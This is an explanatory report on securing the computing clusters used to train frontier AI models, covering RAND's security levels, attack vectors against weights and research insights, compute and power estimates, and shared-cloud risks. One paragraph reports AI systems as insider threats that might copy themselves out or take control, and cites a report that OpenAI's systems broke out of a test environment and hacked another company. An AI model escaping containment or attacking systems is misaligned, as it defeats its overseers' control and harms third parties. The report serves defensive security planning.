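# Computing infrastructure for training frontier AI models securely

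## What does it mean to train a frontier model in a secure setting?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at its time. Developers train one on a cluster, a large set of specialised chips connected by a fast network so they can work on one job. The training run takes weeks or months and produces a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who copies that file can run the model. Training in a secure setting means arranging the building, machines, software and staff so that nobody without authority can steal the weights, tamper with the run or stop it. The precautions needed depend on the attacker, because those that stop a hobbyist do little against an intelligence service that can work on an attack for a year.

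### From data to weights

A neural network passes data through layers of simple arithmetic units, and its weights are the strengths of the connections between those units. The weights start out close to random, and pretraining sets most of their values. Software feeds the model a stretch of text, the model assigns probabilities to what comes next, and an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to make the true continuation more probable. This cycle repeats over trillions of fragments of text, much of it from the internet. Pretraining occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an evidence survey that more than 100 experts helped prepare. The resulting base model stores a broad range of information but follows instructions poorly.

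Post-training makes the base model useful. Developers fine-tune it on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts simulated tasks and each attempt is scored. A task might be a mathematics problem with a known answer, or a folder of broken code with tests that a correct repair would pass. The model writes out its reasoning and commands, an isolated computer runs the commands, a grading program scores the outcome, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make whatever led to high scores more likely. Thousands of attempts can run at the same time. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025, gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone.

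The growing use of reinforcement learning complicates security. In pretraining the model only predicts text, but in reinforcement learning it runs programs, often on machines close to those that hold its weights. The machines that generate its attempts at tasks also need fresh copies of the weights as training updates them, so the weights, which most need protecting, are moving around the cluster for much of the run.

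### The parts of a cluster

Accelerators are the chips that do the arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Each has its own fast memory. A frontier model is too large for the memory of one accelerator, so engineers split the weights across many chips and feed different groups of chips different portions of the data. The chips must combine their results at every step before the next can begin. They do this over the fabric, an internal network much faster than an ordinary internet connection. Storage systems hold the training data, the code and the logs.

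The management plane is the separate set of controllers, networks and software that operators use to start, configure and repair the machines. It typically includes a small computer on each server that keeps working when the server is off and can reload the server's firmware. An intruder who takes over this computer can bypass most of the protections that run in the server's operating system.

Because the accelerators work in step, one failed chip or cable can halt the whole job, and among tens of thousands of chips, failures are frequent. Training software therefore regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the rest of the training state from which the run can resume. Without checkpoints, a fault in the sixth week would force the run to start over. A thief who copied a checkpoint would have the complete weights, so checkpoint storage needs as much protection as the accelerators.

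### What needs protecting, and from whom

Security engineers distinguish three aims, all of which apply to the model's weights, the research code and the data. Confidentiality means that nobody reads or copies these without authorisation, as a thief would by copying a checkpoint. Integrity means that nobody alters them unnoticed. An attacker could breach it by slipping corrupted examples into the training data or a small error into the code, which may make the model behave badly or just learn less than it should. Availability means that authorised people can use them when they need to, which they can't do if a landlord cuts the power to the data centre.

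Sabotage may come to matter as much as theft, which gets most of the attention. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) argued that the incentive to sabotage a rival's training run rises steeply once AI systems do much of the research, because a laboratory that fell behind then might never catch up. She acknowledged that nobody knows how long a delay would have to be to have this effect.

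Possible attackers include criminals, who want something to sell or hold to ransom, and states, which want the capability for themselves or want to deny it to a rival. They also include insiders, meaning the laboratory's own staff, who already have the passwords. The staff of a compute provider, a firm that rents out or operates clusters for others, are another possible threat because they may have physical access to the machines even if they know nothing about the research.

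Recent standards, including a draft for defence against the most capable states, also count the model itself as a threat. Thiergart urged laboratories to treat their AI systems as a new type of insider threat that might try to copy itself out of the data centre or take control of it. In July 2026, OpenAI said that its systems had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, Associated Press).

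### RAND's five security levels

The security of a setting is usually judged against five levels, SL1 to SL5, from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined each level by the class of attacker that a system at that level should stop. The table lists the attacker definitions, as reprinted in a later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), beside a few of the measures that RAND attached to each level.

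| Level | Attacker | Rough size of one operation | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, a cloud provider's data centre |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with fewer resources and real access | Copy-resistant interfaces to the weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent security layers |
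| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Hardware limits on the rate of output, confidential computing (hardware that shields data even while in use), four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, strict limits on suppliers, eight independent layers |

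A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its class of attacker, while the weaker claim for SL5 is that a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the operations against it. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was impossible to achieve at the time and expected that reaching it would take help from the national security community. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some held that the SL3 measures would already stop any attacker, while others held that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

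The levels draw on a catalogue of 38 attack vectors, or ways to reach the weights, in nine categories. Four categories cover conventional hacking: running unauthorised code, abusing credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it, for instance by finding a less well guarded copy. One covers routes specific to AI, such as flaws in machine-learning software. The remaining four are eavesdropping and similar access to data or networks, including reading the stray signals that hardware emits as it runs; physical intrusion, up to armed break-in and military takeover; compromised suppliers; and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planting job candidates.

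Experts scored how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5, assuming the victim was an average technology company. RAND then generally placed each countermeasure at the lowest security level whose attacker could realistically use the vector it addresses. The experts judged eight vectors feasible for states but infeasible for every class up to and including crime syndicates, so a company that plans only against criminals could miss all eight. Strength in one category does not make up for a gap in another, since even perfect encryption does not help if a technician with the keys accepts a bribe.

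The catalogue lists hired firms both as suppliers of services and equipment and as vendors with access to information. RAND counts a cloud provider's data centre as a protection at SL1, but at SL5 it recommends that hardware and software come only from the laboratory itself or from an extremely reliable source.

RAND's scale covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of model weights. It leaves out integrity and availability, although RAND called both important. A cluster could therefore meet the SL4 benchmark and still leave its user at risk of the provider switching it off.

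### How secure laboratories are thought to be

RAND offered its benchmarks as guidance, not as a compliance regime, so a statement that a laboratory "is at SL3" is the judgement of whoever makes it. One of the two public judgements comes from Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry group that aims to make SL5 available to US laboratories. In May 2025 she estimated that most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few might have begun on parts of SL4 and some were much further behind.

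The newer figure dates from late 2026. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The Financial Times cited two unnamed people, Reuters could not verify the account, and neither company immediately responded. One person's impression and one anonymous account are weak evidence, but they agree, and there is no public evidence that any leading laboratory is at SL4. If they are right, the best-known laboratories may be able to keep out organised criminals but cannot count on keeping out a state.

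Bengio and colleagues found that some developers had committed to securing model weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public commitment. They also found that data centres might not withstand the best-resourced attackers. Coordinated effort could bring some improvements quickly, but securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, still lists protecting weights against top-tier adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security.

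As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, and no later case appears to have become public by October 2026. RAND, however, has said that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly: a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak was reported in early 2024. The two accounts seem to differ because those weights leaked from people who had received them legitimately, without a break-in at the developer, which offers little reassurance to a laboratory deciding whom to trust with a copy.

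The clean record also does not show that the defences work. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of state operations they knew of had never become public, and most intrusions by state groups go undiscovered for years.

The copying that has come to light did not require access to model weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) covers a warning by three US security agencies that six China-based firms had used distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. It needs only the finished model's answers, so even a highly secure training cluster would not have prevented it.

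### Why a file is easier to guard than an idea

Weights have one property that favours the defender: bulk. RAND put the storage for a frontier model in the terabytes and noted that most uses of a model do not require anyone to read the file freely. A laboratory can keep the weights on a few servers, let staff reach them only through a restricted interface, and cap the rate at which data leaves. At one megabit per second, a single terabyte would take about 93 days to get out. A page of notes would take a fraction of a second. (RAND's experts argued heatedly over such caps. Some thought them an excellent defence with little cost, others both ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate work.)

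Research ideas take up little space. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call them "algorithmic insights", meaning the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. The same insight may exist in code, in a planning document, on a slide and in the memories of the many engineers who need it to do their jobs. An insight doesn't have to be large to be valuable. The transformer is the design behind most of today's leading models, and its attention mechanism is compact enough that an overheard phone call could have revealed it.

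Stolen weights give the thief a working model immediately. A stolen insight is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but a well-equipped rival can use it in every model it trains afterwards. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, so a few such insights can substitute for a lot of hardware.

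Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors against insights. Most carry over from the 2024 catalogue, but six are new, including former employees, coaxing secrets out of people in conversation, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts in their study ranked human intelligence as the most serious threat. In a case from October 2026 that illustrates this threat, US authorities charged an OpenAI employee with trying to record audio through a device behind a television in a company conference room, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. The charge is for illegal recording, not theft of trade secrets, and his lawyer called the alleged conduct wholly out of character.

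The 2026 report's remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing the research so that few people hold a complete set of insights. At the second of five insight levels, insights are shared only with the teams that need to know them. The fifth level rules out remote work, restricts travel, keeps staff from working across the most sensitive compartments and may include living quarters on site. The study draws on only 20 experts, who disagreed about whether the benefits of the stricter measures outweigh the harm to research. Still, it is hard to dispute the report's central observation that researchers carry insights in their heads when they leave, even if the cluster keeps the weights, code and logs secure.

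### Three ways to get a cluster

A laboratory can own its cluster, rent one, or receive computing capacity from a government. A laboratory that owns its machines can install them in another firm's data centre and rent the space, power and cooling, an arrangement called colocation. A laboratory that rents machines may share them with other customers or have a dedicated cluster to itself. Bengio and colleagues note that some developers pretrain on their own hardware and others on specialised providers' hardware.

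Who counts as an insider depends on who owns the machines and the building. A laboratory that owns both has mainly its own staff and suppliers to vet. Colocation adds the landlord's guards and technicians. A laboratory that rents machines usually has to trust the provider's operators as well, since they run the management plane. On a public machine, a government agency or its contractor does this.

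## How much computing capacity does a frontier training run need?

The size of the cluster largely determines which of these routes is open to a laboratory. A university group can buy a few hundred accelerators and lock them in a room, but few sites can power several hundred thousand. Analysts measure the computation in a training run in FLOP, or arithmetic operations on real numbers. They can use the total to work out how many chips the run needs, how much electricity those chips draw and roughly what they cost.

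### From operations to chips

By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six operations per token for every weight the model uses. (A token is a fragment of text, often a short word.) A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token and trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The number of chips follows from a short formula:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds)

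Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

xAI (now SpaceXAI) released Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that training the model took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and lists it as the largest known run. Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts use as a unit of computing capacity, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, an H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. At that rate, training Grok 4 in 90 days would have needed about 161,000 H100s.

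Each chip also needs its share of a server, network switches and cooling. In March 2025 xAI's Colossus site in Memphis had 200,000 chips and about 300 megawatts (MW) of power, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At that rate the example needs about 240 MW. Epoch AI calculated a similar peak of 1.7 kilowatts per chip by multiplying the H100's own 700 watts by 2.03 for the other hardware and by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion. Average draw during training is about three quarters of the peak, or 1.3 kilowatts.

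Epoch also estimated that Grok 4's training took 246 million H100-hours. Over 90 days, that is about 114,000 chips rather than 161,000. The two estimates agree only if utilisation reached about 56%, which would be unusually high, or if part of the run used faster, lower-precision arithmetic. Both estimates rely on public statements by xAI that Epoch describes as often vague, so they indicate only the rough scale of such a run.

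The table shows how the answer moves when one assumption changes and the others stay as they were.

| Assumption changed | Chips | Power for the whole site |
|---|---|---|
| None (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, H100s, 40% utilisation, 90 days) | 161,000 | 240 MW |
| 180 days | 80,000 | 120 MW |
| 30 days | 482,000 | 720 MW |
| 20% utilisation | 322,000 | 480 MW |
| One fifth of the operations in reinforcement learning, at 10% utilisation | 257,000 | 390 MW |
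| Newer chips (Nvidia GB200), 16-bit numbers | 60,000 | 160 MW |
| Newer chips (Nvidia GB200), 8-bit numbers | 30,000 | 80 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP in total | 32,000 | 48 MW |

Training for longer is the cheapest way to shrink a cluster, since doubling the length of the run halves the number of chips needed. But the model will be more dated when it is finished, which matters in a fast-moving field, and a longer run gives an intruder more time to work.

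Reinforcement learning lowers utilisation. For much of that stage the model writes out attempts at tasks one token at a time, and fetching the weights from memory for each token takes longer than the arithmetic. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the cost of training runs by assuming a utilisation of 15 to 35% for pretraining and 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning figure is uncertain, and the paper's own appendix gives 1 to 10%. The pretraining range is low partly because it describes the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. At 10% utilisation, a fifth of the operations occupies the chips for as long as the other four fifths do at 40%. A FLOP count therefore understates the cluster needed for any model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning.

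The rows for newer chips use figures from Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, a study of a hypothetical run on 3.7 million GB200s with 10 gigawatts of power. The study's figures give 2.7 kilowatts and 5.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each chip. The chip reaches this speed with 8-bit numbers and about half this speed with 16-bit numbers, which are more precise. A laboratory that can train in 8 bits on current hardware could do a run of Grok 4's size with a third of the power that H100s would need.

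### What developers have disclosed about 2026 models

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how much computing the closed models of 2026 took, and estimates for earlier ones are rough. For example, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It graded that estimate "speculative" and gave a probable range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

In December 2026 Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The bound includes reinforcement learning, according to a company clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic said only "most", so its largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used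 more. His own calculations assumed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for one version of Fable, but that figure is a guess.

If the bound is right, some models near the frontier needed a fifth or less of the operations in the worked example. A fifth would require about 32,000 H100s and 48 MW. The bound comes from a company's statement about itself, and no outsider has confirmed it. It also covers only the run that produced each model. It excludes computing the developer may have used to train a larger model whose outputs helped train a smaller one, or to run experiments that provided lessons but never became a product.

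### Computing beyond the final run

A laboratory usually spends months on smaller runs before it begins the final one. It tests ideas at several scales, generates synthetic data (training examples that another model writes) and trains models it never releases. Some runs fail and have to restart from a checkpoint. After the final run, the laboratory must evaluate the model and test its security.

Epoch AI worked out this breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 computing spending from press reports of documents that the company had shown to investors. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development, and another $1.8 billion on inference (running finished models for customers). Epoch estimated the cost of the final training runs for models that OpenAI released or announced from about April 2024 to March 2025. This window is one quarter later than the spending period because models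 come out some time after their training. For GPT-4.5, Epoch assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. It estimated that all the final runs together cost about $500 million, a tenth of the research and development total. The investor documents included projections for the last quarter of 2024, and Epoch warned against treating them as completely reliable.

Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending when they went public in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6% of spending on research computing at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one video model, and falls to about 12% if the company's video models are excluded. Final runs would make up a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because experiments tend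 to leave chips idle more often.

Suppose the 161,000-chip run in the worked example were a laboratory's only release of the year, and every hour of chip time cost the same. The laboratory would need about 175,000 chips all year at MiniMax's share, or about 410,000 at OpenAI's.

A laboratory that follows others might need less computing capacity, because it can learn which ideas work from publications, rumours and rivals' finished models. Denain and Wu looked for this effect but called the evidence from three companies inconclusive. MiniMax's larger share fits the effect, but Z.ai's share does not. A research body with no customers can reduce its needs more reliably by leaving out inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that inference took about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025.

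By the same estimates, OpenAI's total capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million, all with wide margins of error. The worked example would occupy about 9% of OpenAI's fleet. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud providers.

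Security makes it hard to move the work surrounding the final training run to cheaper machines. Evaluation and security testing require the model itself, so they must run on machines secure enough to hold its weights. Early experiments may not involve valuable weights, but they produce research insights that are easy to steal. A laboratory that builds a secure cluster only for the final run would leave most of its research outside that cluster.

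### The largest sites

The largest single sites now have more power than the worked example needs. In November 2026 the largest was the site Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 had about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had about 824 MW. These figures cover only the computing hardware. Epoch assumes by default that cooling and power conversion add about 20% at companies such as Amazon and Google and 40% elsewhere. Without that overhead, the 240 MW example needs about 200 MW, so New Carlisle has enough power for five such runs at once.

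Epoch AI derives most of these numbers from satellite images, permits and visible cooling equipment, and expects about four in five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. New Carlisle's lead over Abilene is smaller than that factor, so the order of the top three is uncertain. A large site also isn't necessarily one large cluster, and many users may share its machines. Epoch counts neighbouring buildings, usually less than 10 km apart, as one data centre if they share an owner or operator, even if no network joins them.

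Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI computing site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 1 was the largest in September 2024, with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, and by late May 2026 Meta's Prometheus site had the equivalent of 760,000. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity companies add worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and that 72% of all computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States.

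Training runs have grown too, though less steadily. Epoch estimates that the computing they use has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites an Epoch breakdown that matches the terms of the formula: each year, clusters gained 1.7 times as many chips, runs lasted 1.5 times as long and chips became 1.4 times as fast. These factors multiply to about 3.6, so they explain only part of the fivefold growth. Individual models can also depart from the trend. Epoch estimated that GPT-5 took less computing to train than GPT-4.5, although earlier generations of GPT had each used around 100 times as much as the one before. Such exceptions, together with Anthropic's bound, make it risky to size a building by extrapolating the trend.

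### Cost and construction time

Epoch estimates that renting the chip time for Grok 4 would have cost about $490 million, at roughly $2 per H100-hour. Building a data centre costs more upfront. In a study of a 10-gigawatt project, Epoch estimated that construction would cost about $12 million per megawatt of computing hardware and that each rack of 72 GB200 chips would cost about $3 million. The total was $90 billion for buildings and $150 billion for racks, or $24 million per megawatt of site power. At that rate, the 80 MW version of the worked example would cost about $1.9 billion as an ordinary commercial facility.

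The largest sites cost tens of billions. Tech Jacks Solutions relays an Epoch estimate of $35 billion for New Carlisle as of May 2026.

Some AI data centers have gone from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Connecting to the grid can take much longer. In the United States, requests to connect a load of 200 MW or more took over 55 months to process, according to Epoch's 10-gigawatt study. Companies shorten the wait by generating their own power on site at first, usually from gas. The 200 MW threshold matters for a secure laboratory because newer chips could bring a single run well below it, but a full year's research at OpenAI's ratio could push the site above it again.

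### Why the chips sit close together

Engineers divide a training run among chips in several ways at once. Tensor parallelism splits a single large multiplication across chips, which must swap partial results many times in each training step. Those chips normally share a rack. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different groups of chips, and each group passes its results to the next. Data parallelism runs complete copies of the model on different portions of the data. At the end of each step, the copies exchange gradients, which are lists of proposed adjustments with one entry per weight, and every copy applies the combined result.

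Signals take longer to travel between distant buildings, and the long cables connecting them usually carry less data than the short ones inside a building. According to NVIDIA, the delay between regions is often 20 milliseconds or more. That is too long for chips that swap results many times within a step, but acceptable for copies of the model that exchange gradients once every few seconds. Data parallelism is therefore the natural way to split a run between buildings. Google used it to train Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data-centre buildings, and NVIDIA tested a similar method on a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

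### Spreading one run over several sites

*Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes an extreme hypothetical case in which 23 data centres beside gas power plants in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of optical fibre, train a single model. The model has 72 trillion weights, and training it takes about 100 days and 100 times the computing used for Grok 4. Under the terminology of *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), this would count as "distributed" rather than "decentralised" training, since one organisation coordinates all the sites.

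The required bandwidth depends on the length of a training step. The run needs about 1.8 million updates to the weights, which leaves about five seconds for each. Epoch allowed the exchange of gradients to take 5% of that, or a quarter of a second. Light in fibre takes about 24 milliseconds to cross the network. Sending 72 trillion 16-bit numbers in the remaining time requires about 6 petabits per second in each direction between neighbouring sites. This is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable.

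Epoch estimated that such a network would need $290 million to lay the fibre and $120 million for switches, together less than 1% of the cost of constructing the data centres. Smaller models need proportionally less bandwidth. A model with 2 trillion weights, the size of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, would need about 170 terabits per second with the same quarter-second for each exchange. An ordinary business connection of 10 gigabits per second could handle a model of only about half a billion weights, even with a full second to send the gradients.

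Other methods reduce the traffic itself. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind method that divides a run into "islands" of chips, which share their progress but do not train in step, so a failure in one does not stop the rest. NeuronFeed reports that the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second across eight data centres, compared with 198 for conventional data parallelism. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, it kept 88% of its training efficiency, while the conventional method fell to 27%. Google tried the method on Gemma, its family of smaller open models, so the results do not show that it works as well for frontier models.

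Training over household internet connections is much further from the frontier. Epoch AI calculated that at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, the simplest form of data parallelism would take 5,000 years to train a model like DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion weights. Groups such as Prime Intellect and Nous Research have used methods that send less data to train models with billions of weights this way.

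Developers mostly prefer to train on one campus if they can get the power. Long links between sites add points of failure and complicate checkpoints and scheduling, and each site needs its own permits and has to recruit its own skilled workers. Epoch expects companies to split a run across sites only when no single location can supply enough electricity, and probably to do so above 10 gigawatts. A run like the worked example needs far less power than that.

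A secure laboratory has a further reason to train at one site, because links between sites could be used to steal the weights. Even a link of 0.84 gigabits per second can carry a terabyte of weights out of a building in under three hours, and the draft SL5 standard restricts connections between sites. Reinforcement learning is technically the easiest part of training to move elsewhere, because the attempts at tasks can run independently, but each site running them would hold the current weights and need the same protection as the main cluster.

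### Training, post-training and safety research

"Access to frontier computing" can refer to jobs that differ in size by a factor of thousands or more. The table gives order-of-magnitude estimates of how many H100-class chips each job needs over 90 days. The estimates assume 1.5 kilowatts per chip and 40% utilisation, except for post-training, where reinforcement learning lowers utilisation to 10%.

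| Job | Total FLOP | Chips | Site power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model (final run only) | 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁶ | 32,000 to 161,000 | 48 to 240 MW |
| Post-training an existing frontier model | 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ | 1,300 to 39,000 | 2 to 58 MW |
| Training a small model from scratch for safety research | 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | 320 to 3,200 | 0.5 to 5 MW |

The range for post-training comes from Epoch's study of OpenAI's spending. Epoch assumed that post-training OpenAI's first reasoning models, such as o1 and o3, took 1% to 30% as much computing as training their base models. The table applies those percentages to a base model of 10²⁶ FLOP. The reasoning models date from 2024, and developers have relied more on reinforcement learning since then, so the upper end may now be too low.

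A modest amount of post-training can greatly improve a model's capabilities. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's figures for pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, and compared them with scores on an index of general capability, as IT之家 reported. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 also had nearly equal losses but scored 127 and 142.5. A laboratory with access to a strong base model could therefore do important work on a cluster far smaller than the one that trained the model. The smaller cluster would need the same security because it would still hold the complete weights of a frontier model.

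Safety research ranges from reading a model's internal signals to training new models with deliberate flaws, so it has no standard computing requirement. The small-model row uses Epoch's range for GPT-4o mini, a compact commercial model from 2024. Many experiments need much less computation. Fine-tuning an open model of 70 billion weights on a billion tokens takes about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which 16 H100s could finish in under a day. Because an open model's weights are already public, the laboratory mainly has to protect its methods and results. Research on how the most capable closed models behave, however, requires either those models' weights or the cooperation of the company that holds them.

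## Why not use a share of an ordinary public cloud?

A public cloud rents out machines from a large shared pool. Customers request machines through a web page or a program, the provider's scheduling software assigns free ones, and they return to the pool after use. This suits small jobs, such as fine-tuning an open model on 16 chips, but is poorly suited to a frontier training run, which needs a large block of neighbouring chips for months. Sharing a facility also adds people who might attack the run and routes they could use. The security benefit of a dedicated cluster is limited, however, because most of the weaknesses that analysts have found in AI data centres also exist in clusters with only one user.

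### One run needs one block of chips

If a web server fails, another can take over its visitors, but the chips in a training run normally work in step, so they must all be available, well connected and in working order at the same time. Cloud operators, however, try to keep every chip busy, and may divide a single accelerator among several customers, as Guo and Tomlinson note in *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *MoFa* (2025), a paper on predicting the speed of training runs, lists the reallocation of resources among the reasons runs stop, alongside hardware and network faults.

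Such faults are routine. Meta counted 419 interruptions in 54 days while pretraining Llama 3, or about one every three hours, according to *Mycroft* (2025). *LLM-PRISM* (2026) gives the size of that cluster as 16,000 H100s. Larger clusters fail more often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes synchronous training in which each recovery stalled the run for about 10 minutes and only 44% of the time went to useful training. If recovery accounted for all the lost time, the run was failing about every 18 minutes. The paper proposes dividing the chips into groups that each hold a full copy of the model, so that when a chip fails, its group restarts while the others keep training. This cut the stall to 3 minutes and raised useful training time to 80%.

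A part that slows down is harder to find than one that stops, because it may raise no alarm while every other chip waits for it. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an analysis of training on 504 GPUs, describes servers that operators repeatedly excluded because they had become slow. It also cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs, where slow components affected 59% of the jobs that used 512 to 1,024 GPUs and delayed them by 35% on average. Chips can also produce wrong answers without an error message, a fault called silent data corruption. Meta attributed six of its interruptions to this fault, and Google estimated that it occurred every week or two while Gemini was training, according to *LLM-PRISM*.

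A laboratory that keeps the same machines for months can learn which ones are weak and replace them, and it does not compete with other customers for network capacity. But exclusive use would not prevent every delay. *From Detection to Recovery* and *SCOUT* (2026), a paper on locating faults, both cite another study, which found that lagging chips wasted 10.4% of all GPU-hours. The main causes were uneven division of the work and pauses while software freed up memory, both of which would also occur on a dedicated cluster. A laboratory can also reserve a fixed block of chips inside a public cloud, which meets most of the operational need. The main reason to use a wholly dedicated cluster is therefore security.

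### Other customers on the same hardware

Cloud providers mostly use software to keep customers apart. Several customers may share one server, each using a virtual machine or container that looks like a separate computer. A flaw in the software that separates them could expose the server or one customer's memory to another customer. Guo and Tomlinson also warn that data can remain in an accelerator's memory when one customer's job ends and another's begins, and that information can leak through shared hardware. They don't estimate how likely any of this is.

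According to SecurityWeek, Lava Labs found in a report that systems designed for trusted operators now carry valuable work from unrelated customers. A scientific supercomputer typically serves researchers its operator has approved, while a cloud accepts almost anyone who can pay.

Renting whole servers, an arrangement called bare metal, avoids sharing a machine with other customers at the same time, but previous customers still pose a risk. A customer with full control of a server may be able to alter its firmware, the low-level software that starts the machine, and such changes can survive even if all the disks are replaced. The usual remedy is a hardware root of trust, a tamper-resistant component that checks the firmware before it runs. Operators also need to clear accelerator memory between jobs.

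NVIDIA expects AI clouds to go further. Its list of requirements for them, *security and identity management*, requires "hard physical or logical isolation" for network, data and computing, with separate control systems for different customers. Logical isolation means separation by software, so a provider could comply while unrelated customers still share a building and a network.

Sharing also creates what Guo and Tomlinson call a three-way "trust dilemma". Users want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights, and operators want to protect the data centre from customers' code. A laboratory that trains its own model is both user and model owner, so trust is needed only between it and the operator. If it also runs the cluster, the dilemma disappears, and the laboratory alone is responsible for preventing a breach.

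### Weaknesses that a single user still faces

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, examined the simplest case, a data centre with one owner and one user that is dedicated to training frontier models. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) looks for places where widely used security standards make assumptions about network layout, or about where operators can observe and block traffic, that are false at such a site. The standards include several from NIST, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 and the SOC 2 audit scheme.

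FAI found six main gaps in the standards. It concluded only that the standards were written for other kinds of facility, not that they are bad. The study covers documents, so it cannot show how secure any particular data centre is. Because FAI found the gaps in the single-user case, a laboratory cannot close them just by having a cluster to itself.

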